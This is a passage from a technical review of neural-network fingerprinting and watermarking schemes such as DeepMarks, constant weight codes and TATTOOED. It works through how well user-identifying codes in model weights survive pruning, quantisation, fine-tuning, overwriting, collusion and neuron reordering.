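Every score shrinks by the factor $1-q$, and the last term adds a random error with a standard deviation of about $\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In practice, users prune the individual weights before the owner averages them, but each score is also a weighted sum of those weights, so it shrinks in the same way.

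For normally distributed weights, pruning the smallest fraction $R$ gives

$$q = R - 2t\,\varphi(t),$$

where $t$ is the cutoff in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The assumption is reasonable for image classifiers: Kuribayashi, Yasui and Malik (2023), in *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model*, found that the weights in each layer of three widely used networks were close to normally distributed.

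| Smallest weights removed | Share of squared size removed | A score of +1 falls to about |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 65% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.08 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Pruning the smallest half of the weights hardly affects the code, because those weights contribute little to the scores. But an owner who uses the DeepMarks threshold of 0.85 will start to misread 1s once a user has pruned about 63% of the weights.

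She could tolerate more pruning by reading only the sign of each score. The random error never exceeds half of $\lVert w\rVert$. In the layer with 576 averaged weights, that is about 0.15 if training leaves the weights near their usual starting size, so a score of 0.44 would nearly always keep its sign. At 99% pruning, the error is about as large as the score, so many signs would be wrong.

Signs are less useful against colluders, because the owner has to distinguish positions where every colluder has a 1 from positions where exactly one has a 0. With five colluders, the scores for these two kinds of position are 1 and 0.6 before pruning, but about 0.44 and 0.26 after the colluders prune 90% of the weights. The gap after pruning is not much larger than the random error.

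### The DeepMarks results

The DeepMarks tests gave much better results. In the 2018 preprint, Chen and colleagues read every code correctly at every pruning rate they tried, up to 99.99% on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell once they pruned more than 90% of the weights, or 95% on MNIST. They could still identify up to five colluders after pruning 10%, 50% or 99% of the weights.

In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues contrast this with Uchida's watermark, which they say tolerates pruning of up to 65%. That figure comes from a separate experiment and may be a poor guide to the method's limit. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) tested two white-box methods with 128-bit marks in a dense layer of a wide residual network and found that both withstood a wide range of pruning rates.

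The DeepMarks results are hard to reconcile with the expected effect of pruning. At 99% pruning, a score of +1 should fall to about 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.85. The owner would read 31 zeros no matter who had leaked the model, and could only guess who the colluders were.

Retraining doesn't explain the difference. The preprint doesn't mention any retraining in this test. In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues retrained the network after pruning and kept the pruned weights at zero, but they used only the ordinary loss, which did nothing to pull the scores back towards +1 and −1.

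Pruning 99.99% of a layer with 36,864 weights leaves four. Even if the owner could set those four freely, at most about 1 in 7,200 choices of the secret matrix would let her raise all 25 of a user's 1s above the threshold. If the marked layer on MNIST was the first one, as the preprint says, it had 288 weights, and pruning 99% of them would leave three.

Neither paper says how many weights the marked layer kept. The 2019 paper says that the researchers pruned the "target layer", which should mean the marked one. If they actually pruned the whole network with a single cutoff, a layer with unusually large weights would have kept a larger fraction of them than other layers did, but pruning 99.99% of even a million-weight network leaves only 100 weights in total. Or they may have read the codes from weights saved before pruning. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the tests are poor evidence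 that DeepMarks survives extreme pruning. Its survival at 50% is much more believable because it agrees with the arithmetic.

A code in a small layer may also survive because pruning that layer heavily can harm the model. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), the first layer of an intrusion-detection network had 192 weights. Keeping the 96 largest and pruning the other layers by 80% damaged the network's recognition of four classes, but spreading the 96 remaining weights across all the filters damaged none.

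### Codes made mostly of zeros

Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Coded DNN Watermark*, designed a watermark that makes use of the way pruning works. It uses a constant weight code, in which every codeword has the same number of 1s. (The "weight" of a codeword is its number of 1s and has nothing to do with the weights of the network.)

The owner secretly selects $L$ individual weights, one for each position in the codeword. For a 1, she raises the weight's absolute value to at least an upper threshold $T_1$. For a 0, she lowers it to at most a lower threshold $T_0$. To read the codeword, she ranks the selected weights by absolute value and reads the $\alpha$ largest as 1s, where $\alpha$ is the fixed number of 1s in the codeword.

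The table shows a made-up codeword with two 1s, an upper threshold of 0.030 and a lower threshold of 0.015. The user prunes every weight with an absolute value below 0.020.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original weight | 0.011 | −0.018 | 0.004 | −0.022 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Marked weight | 0.011 | −0.030 | 0.004 | −0.015 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
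| After pruning | 0 | −0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |

Pruning has only shrunk the weights that encode 0s. The two largest weights are still at positions 2 and 5, so the owner reads the codeword correctly.

Six positions with two 1s give 15 codewords, enough to store three bits. In general, a codeword can store $k$ bits if

$$\binom{L}{\alpha} \ge 2^k.$$

One code that Yasui and colleagues tested stores 128 bits in 722 positions, 20 of which are ones. The owner chooses $T_1$ according to how much pruning the code should survive. If the weights are normally distributed, $T_1$ must be about 1.6 standard deviations for the code to survive 90% pruning and about 2.2 for 97%.

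Yasui and colleagues tested ten 128-bit marks with each of four codes in two larger image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. They put the marks in a layer they added to sort flowers into 17 types. The marks caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. They designed the thresholds to withstand pruning of up to 97.56% for VGG16 and 92.61% for ResNet50. They read every mark correctly at pruning rates up to 97% for VGG16 and 92% for ResNet50, but none at 98% and 93%.

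The code fails suddenly because most of the weights that encode 1s start below $T_1$, and the owner raises them to exactly $T_1$. Once the pruning cutoff passes $T_1$, pruning removes all of those weights at once.

Retraining the pruned networks for five epochs had little effect on the VGG16 marks, but 60% to 90% of the ResNet50 marks failed at pruning rates of 91% and 92%. Yasui and colleagues suggest that the weights in this layer of ResNet50 change more easily during retraining. The gap between the two thresholds was also smaller (0.005, against 0.013 for VGG16), so smaller shifts in the weights could change the ranking.

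These marks were in a layer near the output, which users often replace when they adapt a model to a new task. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore moved the code to the convolutional layers and kept the marked weights fixed during training. They embedded 256-bit marks and report reading them all correctly after pruning up to 99% of the weights, and after a few epochs of retraining. Only the longest of their four codes, with 32 ones in 3,307 positions, is designed to survive pruning above 99%. The others have limits between 96% and 98%, so the 99% result probably applies only to the longest.

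### Giving each user a constant weight code

Both methods are watermarks, but the owner could use them to identify users by giving each user a different codeword in the same secret positions. Some codewords in the basic code differ in only two positions, though, which is too few to tell users apart reliably.

Choosing codewords at random would largely solve this. Two random codewords with 20 ones in 722 positions share 0.55 ones on average. If the owner named a user only when at least 10 of the 20 ones matched, an unrelated model would have about a three-in-a-million chance of matching any of a million users. The leaker's code could lose half of its ones and still match.

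The code would be less robust to pruning if two users colluded by averaging their weights. With the VGG16 thresholds of 0.026 and 0.013, a weight that carries a 1 for one user and a 0 for the other would average at most about 0.02. Both users' 1s would still rank highest, so the owner could identify the pair by looking for about 40 ones instead of 20. But if the colluders then pruned 75% of the weights, they would remove nearly all of those 1s, whereas a single copy's code survives pruning of up to 97%.

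Colluders could also look for the marked weights by comparing their copies. Unlike a random projection, these codes make large changes to individual weights, so if the copies are otherwise similar, the colluders can find those weights and make them equal. Neither paper tests this attack on marks that differ between users.

### Quantisation and pruning in language models

Quantisation should usually do less damage to a code in the weights than heavy pruning, because it rounds the weights instead of removing them. If the weights are normally distributed and a 4-bit format spaces its 16 values evenly over four standard deviations on either side of zero, the rounding errors amount to about 2.4% of the weights' squared size. That is about a third of what a user removes by pruning half the weights. With 8 bits, the errors amount to less than 0.01%.

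Tests on language models broadly agree with this. In *LineageMark* (2026), four successive contributors each wrote a mark into the weights of OPT-1.3B. All four marks survived 8-bit quantisation, and more than 90% of each survived 4-bit quantisation. These marks identify people who worked on the model rather than people who received a copy.

Liu, Shin and Wang, who do give each licensee a separate mark, tested quantisation on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. After quantising the attention weights to two bits with two common methods, or three bits with a third, they could still read at least 95.3% of the marks from the weights and 90.9% through queries. Quantising Mistral's leaked model therefore would not necessarily have destroyed its mark.

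Pruning tests on language models mostly use lower rates than tests on image classifiers. *LineageMark* pruned weights at random, and all four marks survived at rates of 20% and 40%, but at 60% one mark fell to 84% and another to 97%. Random pruning is a severe test for this kind of code because removing 60% of the weights at random also removes about 60% of their total squared magnitude. A user who pruned the smallest weights first would have to remove about 91% of the weights to reduce the total by as much.

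*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a version with a separate key for each user. It reports that the owner could still detect the marks after pruning and after 4-bit quantisation. The researchers also averaged the weights of several users' copies and tried each colluder's key on the result. Averaging tests like this exist for marks in language models' weights, but not for secret prompts and answers.

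The same arithmetic doesn't apply to codes read from a model's answers, because pruning can change an answer even if it removes little of the weights' squared size. In *EditMark* (2025), magnitude pruning could remove the mark, but it also substantially reduced the model's performance on some tests. *EmbTracker*'s mark survived pruning rates of up to 60%, by which point the model did worse than before its federated training. Error correction helps marks survive. *From Bits to Beliefs* spreads a coded ownership mark over many answers, and after 10% to 40% pruning, most models still gave enough correct bits for the owner to recover it.

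### When pruning changes the shape of a layer

Structured pruning removes whole channels, neurons or attention heads instead of scattered weights. It appeals to honest users because the smaller model runs faster on ordinary hardware, while a model with scattered zeros may need special support to do so. It can also change the dimensions of the marked layer, so the owner can no longer assume that the layer fits her projection matrix.

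If a user removes 16 of the 64 filters in a marked DeepMarks layer, the average of the other 48 still has 576 numbers, so the matrix still fits. Much of the code should survive, because the embedding loss pushes all the filters in the same direction. But if he removes 16 channels from the layer before it, the marked layer loses a quarter of its inputs and the average has only 432 numbers. The owner must then work out which columns of the matrix to leave out. Even if she does, the scores will fall by about a quarter, to around 0.75, which is below her threshold.

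She may be able to find the missing columns by comparing the leaked layer with her original. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) gives some evidence that realignment works against attacks that rearrange a network without removing information. Splitting neurons and similar changes reduced the match with Uchida's watermark to between 47% and 55%, about chance level. Realigning the layers restored the match to 100%. Structured pruning is harder to reverse because it deletes channels.

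Ownership marks read from a language model's outputs have often failed under structured pruning. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) tested four such marks on Llama-2-7B after pruning it in four ways. They removed 5% of the model when choosing parts by weight size (L1 and L2 norms), and 20% when choosing at random or by estimated effect on the loss (Taylor pruning).

| Method | Before pruning | Random, 20% | L1 norm, 5% | L2 norm, 5% | Taylor, 20% |
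|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HashChain | 90% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| ProFlingo | 100% | 24% | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| EverTracer | 98% | 27% | 13% | 16% | 72% |

The figures are success rates, which the methods define differently, so the drop within each row is more informative than comparing rows. All four methods lost much of their signal at pruning rates where magnitude pruning would hardly affect a code in the weights. *SRAF* (2025) reports a similar failure, with success close to zero after L1 and L2 structured pruning. None of these tests measured whether a user's code could be read from the weights of the remaining channels.

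Some intrinsic fingerprints survive pruning better. In *AttnDiff* (2026), methods that compare weights directly failed after aggressive structured pruning, but comparing attention patterns still gave a similarity of at least 0.9879 between each pruned model and its original. An owner could use such a method to show that a heavily pruned model came from hers, but not to identify which user's copy was pruned.

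## Whether the code survives further training and deliberate overwriting

Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights slightly, whereas pruning removes some and leaves the rest unchanged. A user who fine-tunes their copy on their own data therefore disturbs the whole code, but perhaps only a little.

### How far training moves the scores

Let $d$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the averaged weights. The owner then computes

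$$X(w+d) = Xw + Xd,$$

so the extracted fingerprint shifts by $Xd$. The user doesn't know $X$, and the ordinary loss doesn't contain it, so $d$ should have no particular relation to the owner's secret directions. In that case each score shifts by a random amount, with a standard deviation equal to the length of $d$.

In the layer with 576 averaged weights, that length is 24 times the typical change in one averaged weight. The table shows how often the owner would misread a score that started at +1.

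| Typical change in an averaged weight | Typical shift in a score | 1s misread with a threshold of 0.85 | 1s misread from the sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 0.005 | 0.12 | 11% | Almost none |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 27% | Almost none |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 38% | 2% |

Embedding the code changes each averaged weight by about 0.01. Fine-tuning that moves the weights equally far in unrelated directions leaves every sign intact, but it makes an owner who uses the DeepMarks threshold misread a quarter of the 1s. Averaging over the filters gives some extra protection, because if the 64 filters change independently, their average changes only an eighth as much as a single weight does.

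The assumption that $d$ is unrelated to the code is only approximately true. If the code reduces the model's accuracy, ordinary training will tend to undo the changes that carry it. Many training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting. Unless the rest of the training offsets this, the scores shrink in proportion, and a 15% reduction is enough to take a score from +1 to the threshold.

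As with pruning, the argument applies only to codes that the owner reads directly from the weights. Xu and colleagues report in *EverTracer* that some secret questions and answers in language models weaken under further training.

### Training that moves the weights too far

The shift grows as the weights move further from their starting values. Long training, high learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) and a new task that needs different features from the old one all move them further. A user who adapts an image classifier to new classes usually has to replace its output layer, which destroys any code there, and the earlier layers may also have to change considerably.

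No code in the weights can survive distillation, in which a user trains a new network from scratch to imitate his copy's answers. The new network starts from its own random weights and never receives the old ones, so the owner would read the same kind of string from it as from any unrelated model. Liu and colleagues' survey of identity marks for language models lists distillation as a threat to trigger-based marks too. The new network learns the prescribed answer to a trigger only if something in its training material reveals that answer.

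Codes in pictures may be an exception. Fei and colleagues describe earlier work in which generators trained only on watermarked pictures produced watermarked pictures. A generator trained on the output of one user's copy might pick up that user's code in the same way, although the earlier work used a single watermark rather than a different code for each user.

### Two DeepMarks tests of fine-tuning

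In the 2018 preprint, Chen and colleagues retrained fingerprinted MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the ordinary loss alone, then repeated their collusion tests. The owner could still identify every group of up to five colluders without accusing anyone else.

This tests fine-tuning, and it is fairly demanding for the scores because an exact match requires every bit to be right. But the description omits how long the retraining lasted, what learning rate the researchers used, and whether they trained on new data. If a network has already learned its task, retraining it on the same pictures will change it little. The result supports the claim that the code survives mild retraining on the same task, but it doesn't show what happens when a user adapts the model to a different one.

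In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues define the attack as retraining on a user's new dataset, but they simulate it by adding random Gaussian noise to the weights. As they increased the noise, the networks' test error rose sooner than the share of misread bits. They conclude that a user cannot remove the code without hurting the model's performance.

The noise test supports that conclusion only weakly. Random noise is unrelated to $X$, so the test can't show whether the changes made by fine-tuning are also unrelated to $X$, which is what makes them harmless to the code. The test also exaggerates how much accuracy a user would lose. Noise moves the weights in every direction, including ones that ruin the classifier, while training moves them in ways that keep it working. A fine-tuned network can therefore end up as far from its starting point as a noisy one and still classify well.

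This outcome is also unsurprising given how much noise it takes to shift the scores. In a layer with 64 filters and 576 averaged weights, independent noise of size $\sigma$ in each weight shifts the scores by about $3\sigma$, so shifting them by 0.15 would take noise of about 0.05. If the weights are close to their usual starting size of 0.06, that noise is nearly as large as the weights themselves, and few classifiers would work well after it was added.

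So the preprint's test is the better evidence, even though some of its details are missing. Neither paper reports training a copy on a new task or trying settings chosen to remove the code.

### Writing a second code over the first

Li and colleagues distinguish robust marks, which withstand normal use such as fine-tuning, from secure marks, which also withstand deliberate removal. The 2019 paper includes one test of deliberate removal, which assumes a user who knows how DeepMarks works but doesn't know the owner's secret matrices. The user makes his own matrices and code, then trains his copy of the network to carry that code too. He is trying to damage the original code, not to pass for another customer.

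Chen and colleagues had all 31 users do this and averaged the results. The bit error rate is the share of the owner's bits that she misreads.

| Network | Accuracy before the second code | Second code in another layer: accuracy | Second code in another layer: bit error rate | Second code in the same layer: accuracy | Second code in the same layer: bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.72% | 99.68% | 0 | 99.69% | 0.06 |
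| CIFAR-10 | 92.03% | 91.90% | 0 | 91.96% | 0.01 |

The test that overwrote a different layer mainly shows that the extra training did little to the marked layer. When the marked layer itself was overwritten, the owner misread about two of the 31 bits per copy on MNIST, and about one bit in every three copies on CIFAR-10.

Chen and colleagues require an exact match, so even one wrong bit makes identification fail. But any two codes in this codebook differ in ten positions, so an owner who accepted the nearest code could correct up to four wrong bits. An average of two wrong bits would seldom stop her from identifying a single leaker.

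In this test, colluders tried to overwrite the owner's code. They agreed on a layer, each embedded a new code there, and then they averaged that layer across their copies. The detection rate fell significantly for small groups when they chose the same layer as the owner, but she identified them as well as before when they chose a different one.

Small groups are probably affected most because the new codes are unrelated and partly cancel when many users average their copies. A small group also leaves the owner more 1s to read correctly, and an exact match requires every one of them to stay above the threshold. A single user's code has 25, two colluders have 20 in common, and five have at most 11.

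The measured error rates are lower than the algebra implies. A second 31-bit code should move the averaged weights about as far as the first did. In a layer with 576 averaged weights, this should cause roughly a quarter of the 1s, or a fifth of all the bits, to be misread. Even in a layer four times as large, 8% or 9% of the bits should be misread, but Chen and colleagues report 1% for CIFAR-10. They give neither the layer's size nor the scores, so it is unclear why their code did so well.

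An attacker doesn't know which layer the owner marked but could write new codes into several. Chen and colleagues argue that this might harm the model's performance. Their results give little support for that, since overwriting one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points and they didn't test overwriting several at once.

The closest evidence from language models is *LineageMark*, where earlier contributors' marks stayed readable after later ones were added. But those contributors were cooperating, and the method was designed to make room for later marks. An attacker could choose a stronger second mark, limited only by how much damage to the model they would accept.

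*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a term to the owner's training loss that is meant to make the network's performance drop sharply if someone overwrites the mark. An attacker can still destroy the mark, but should be left with a poor model.

### Spreading each bit over many weights

An owner can also make the code harder to disturb. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) uses a technique from mobile phone networks, where many phones transmit on the same frequency at once and the base station separates them by giving each its own pseudo-random pattern. The method is a watermark, but an owner could put a different message in each user's copy.

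The owner selects $R$ weights and generates a secret pattern $c_i$ of $R$ plus and minus signs for each bit. If $W_T$ is the list of original weights and $b_i$ is +1 or −1, the marked weights are

$$W = W_T + \gamma \sum_i b_i c_i.$$

To read bit $i$, she subtracts the original weights and multiplies the difference by the same pattern. If fine-tuning has changed the weights by $d$, she gets

$$y_i = \gamma R\, b_i + \gamma \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\,(c_i \cdot c_j) + c_i \cdot d.$$

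The first term is the bit she wants, the second is interference from the other bits, and the third is the effect of fine-tuning. The signal grows in proportion to $R$, while the other two terms usually grow only with $\sqrt{R}$, because their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If she uses 10,000 weights and each bit changes a weight by a tenth as much as fine-tuning later does, the signal is still ten times the typical error from fine-tuning.

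She also encodes the message with an error-correcting code that doubles its length, so she can recover it even if she misreads some bits. Another 200 bits, which she knows in advance, let her estimate how noisy the suspect model is before decoding the rest.

Pagnotta and colleagues tested the mark on a small MNIST network and on VGG16, the image classifier used in the BlackCATT experiments. They read every bit correctly in each of these tests:

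| Training after marking | Length of training | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 new MNIST images | 100 epochs | 152 bits |
| 10,000 new CIFAR-10 images | 100 epochs | 1-kilobyte image |
| As many new images as in the original training, on both datasets | 1,000 epochs | 152 bits (MNIST) and 1 kilobyte (CIFAR-10) |
| REFIT, four versions, on CIFAR-10 | As long as the original training | 152 bits |

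REFIT is a set of fine-tuning methods that other researchers designed to remove marks. Its four versions differ in whether they use extra unlabelled pictures and whether they protect the weights that matter most for the task. All of them weakened the signal, but none produced a wrong bit in the decoded message.

In the paper's comparison, REFIT defeated all four older methods. This doesn't cleanly measure how much spreading helps, because at least two of the four rely on triggers and so fail for different reasons. Another also hides its mark in the weights, but REFIT's own inventors had trouble finding settings that removed that mark completely. Pagnotta and colleagues say REFIT makes DeepMarks unreliable too, but they give no measurements for it. They don't test spreading and error correction separately.

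The strength of the mark is uncertain too. The paper gives $\gamma$ as 0.09. With about 500 bits after encoding, the formula would change a typical weight by about 2, which is far larger than most weights in such networks. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 84.35% to 84.30%, so the actual changes must have been much smaller. A reader therefore can't use the published $\gamma$ to calculate how much further training the mark would tolerate.

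The larger message is one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, which is close to the length of the shortest proven Tardos code for five colluders among 1,000 users. The test shows that a network like VGG16 can hold a code of roughly this length through long retraining. But the error correction assumes that the copy carries one message, so if two users averaged their copies, the decoder might return a message that neither of them had. To trace colluders, an owner would have to use the undecoded scores.

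The model's owner must also keep the original weights, which aren't needed to read a DeepMarks code. But she can mark a copy without retraining it. Pagnotta and colleagues marked a network with about 200,000 weights in 11 seconds.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) applies the same idea to one weight matrix in a language model, partly so that an owner can tell when and where a theft happened. The researchers set the change per weight to $6\sigma/\sqrt{R}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. A bit's signal is then six times as large as the typical contribution of the unmarked weights, so it would stand out even without the original for comparison. To make early fine-tuning less likely to erode the mark, they also computed the direction in which training on one batch of text would move the layer's weights, and removed that direction from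 the mark. Marking the matrix took a tenth of a second. They measured the signal during ordinary fine-tuning but did not test deliberate removal.

### Training against the worst small change

When the code is in an image generator's pictures, the owner reads it with a second neural network, so the algebra for codes in the weights doesn't apply. A small change to the generator's weights in some directions could garble many bits at once, so Fei and colleagues train the generator to tolerate such changes.

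At each training step, they find the direction in which a small change to the decoder's weights $\theta$ would most increase the fingerprint loss $L_m$, the measure of how badly the reading network recovers the code. They then calculate that loss again at the shifted weights:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = L_m(\theta + \delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_m(\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ is a fixed step size of 0.05. Training lowers $L_{\text{reg}}$ together with the ordinary losses. If the code is readable at $\theta$ but not at $\theta + \delta^*$, the new term is large, and training moves the decoder towards weights where the code is readable throughout the neighbourhood.

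The researchers then fine-tuned marked generators without the fingerprint loss and still recovered more than 90% of the bits after 10,000 steps. Without the extra term, the recovery rate was about seven percentage points lower. Three earlier methods also did worse than the full method.

The difference between 90% and 83% accuracy is important because the owner needs 41 of the 48 bits to match. She would match about 43 on average at 90%, and about 40 at 83%. If the errors were independent, she could attribute about 90% of single pictures at the higher accuracy and 42% at the lower. With access to the leaked model, she could do better in both cases by generating many pictures and taking the majority value for each bit, as long as the errors varied from picture to picture.

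The extra term protects against only one kind of worst case. Fei and colleagues approximate the most harmful change with a single step instead of searching for it, and a determined user could train for longer or move the weights further than $\delta^*$ does. They also tested only fine-tuning that ignores the code, not a user who trains his copy specifically to confuse a network like the owner's.

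### Reordered and rescaled neurons

A user can make a code unreadable without any training by reordering or rescaling neurons so that the changes cancel out. An owner can do the same to ruin averaged copies. The network's outputs stay the same, but its weights no longer match the owner's projection matrix. Rescaling by a positive number cancels out if multiplying the input to the function between layers by that number multiplies its output by the same number, as in most image classifiers.

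Averaging over the filters makes DeepMarks immune to one such change. Suppose a marked layer has two filters, each with one weight per input channel, and three input channels. The first filter is (5, 1, 3) and the second is (3, −1, 1), so the average is (4, 0, 2). The owner reads one score with the secret row (1, 2, −1). In every row of the table, the user has adjusted the neighbouring layer to keep the network's output the same.

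| Change | Averaged weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0, 2) | 2 |
| The two filters trade places | (4, 0, 2) | 2 |
| The first filter becomes three times as large | (9, 1, 5) | 6 |
| The first and third input channels trade places | (2, 0, 4) | −2 |
| The weights for the first input channel shrink to a quarter | (1, 0, 2) | −1 |

Chen and colleagues average the weights over the marked layer's filters so that reordering those filters has no effect. But reordering the filters in the previous layer rearranges the marked layer's input channels, so the averaged weights are multiplied by the wrong columns of the projection matrix. Rescaling the filters in either layer also changes the average.

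If a user reordered all 64 input channels of the 576-weight layer, the scores would look like those of an unrelated network, typically about 0.3 in size. An owner using a threshold of 0.85 would nearly always read a string of 0s and fail to identify the leaker.

A user could not disrupt a code in the first layer by reordering its input channels, because those channels are the picture's colours and rearranging them would change what the network accepts. The preprint names this layer, but it seems too small to hold the code.

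*MeMark* (2026) measured the effect in a spiking neural network, in which neurons add up their input and send a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The researchers reordered all 128 channels of a layer, which moved the mark to other positions without removing it. The network's outputs changed by less than 0.000003, but the bit error rate when reading the mark from the neurons' internal values rose to 0.438, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

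### Putting the neurons back in order

The owner can usually undo a reordering of neurons because she has the original network. Pagnotta and colleagues compare the incoming weights of every neuron in the suspect layer with those of every neuron in the original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of weights are the same or differ only in scale. They move each neuron back to the position of its best match, rearrange the next layer accordingly, and repeat this for each layer. They report reading the whole watermark afterward.

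If the user has also fine-tuned the copy, the highest cosine similarity will be below 1, but it should still exceed the others as long as the neurons haven't changed too much. *Find the Lady* (2023) studied this combination of reordering and noise, and found that even neurons that give the same output for the same input can have consistently different weights, which helps the owner tell them apart.

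*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) instead identifies neurons by how they respond to specially prepared inputs. The owner prepares the inputs in advance so that each neuron responds in a characteristic pattern, then looks for the same patterns in the suspect network. Since a neuron's output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons before it, she doesn't have to restore the order of the earlier layers first.

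Some users may also change the number of neurons. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) notes that existing methods require the suspect network to have the same structure as the original, and shows that changing the structure can make the watermark unreadable without affecting what the network does. The owner can often recover the original structure, but the neurons may still be in a different order or on a different scale. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* warns that the watermark may then remain unreadable even after a correct recovery, because most methods read weights at fixed positions. When the attack had not changed the order or scale, recovery brought the match with several watermarks back to almost 100%.

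Another design does not require realigning the filters. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) puts an ownership mark into certain frequency components of the filters. These components describe how quickly the weights vary across a filter. The paper proves that they stay stable during training, and that reordering or rescaling the filters reorders or rescales them in the same way. After shuffling the filters in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the researchers detected the mark every time on four datasets. Identifying users would still require a version that stores a different string in each copy.

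### Codes made from the order itself

Transformers, the design behind language models such as Llama, allow many such rearrangements. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) lists at least four places where the owner or a user can reorder parts without changing the output, including the attention heads and the neurons between them. In the attention layers, someone can also multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and cancel the effect in another. This mixes the neurons instead of reordering them, so comparing neurons one by one would no longer find the right matches.

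*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to mark copies of Llama so that each can be traced to its user. The user's identification number has one byte for each block of the model, and each byte selects one of 256 possible orders for that block. With 40 blocks, this gives a 320-bit code. To read a byte, the owner compares the leaked block with the original in all 256 orders and picks the closest match.

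The method needs no retraining, and the marked copy gives the same answers as the original. Moderate fine-tuning should rarely make the wrong order the closest match, because it changes the weights much less than swapping whole neurons does. Deliberate reordering is a greater threat, since it replaces the code without harming the model. According to the 2023 paper, if a user repeats only one kind of rearrangement, the mark remains in the others. A user who repeated all of them would erase the code completely, and realigning the copy with the original would only recover the owner's unmarked model.
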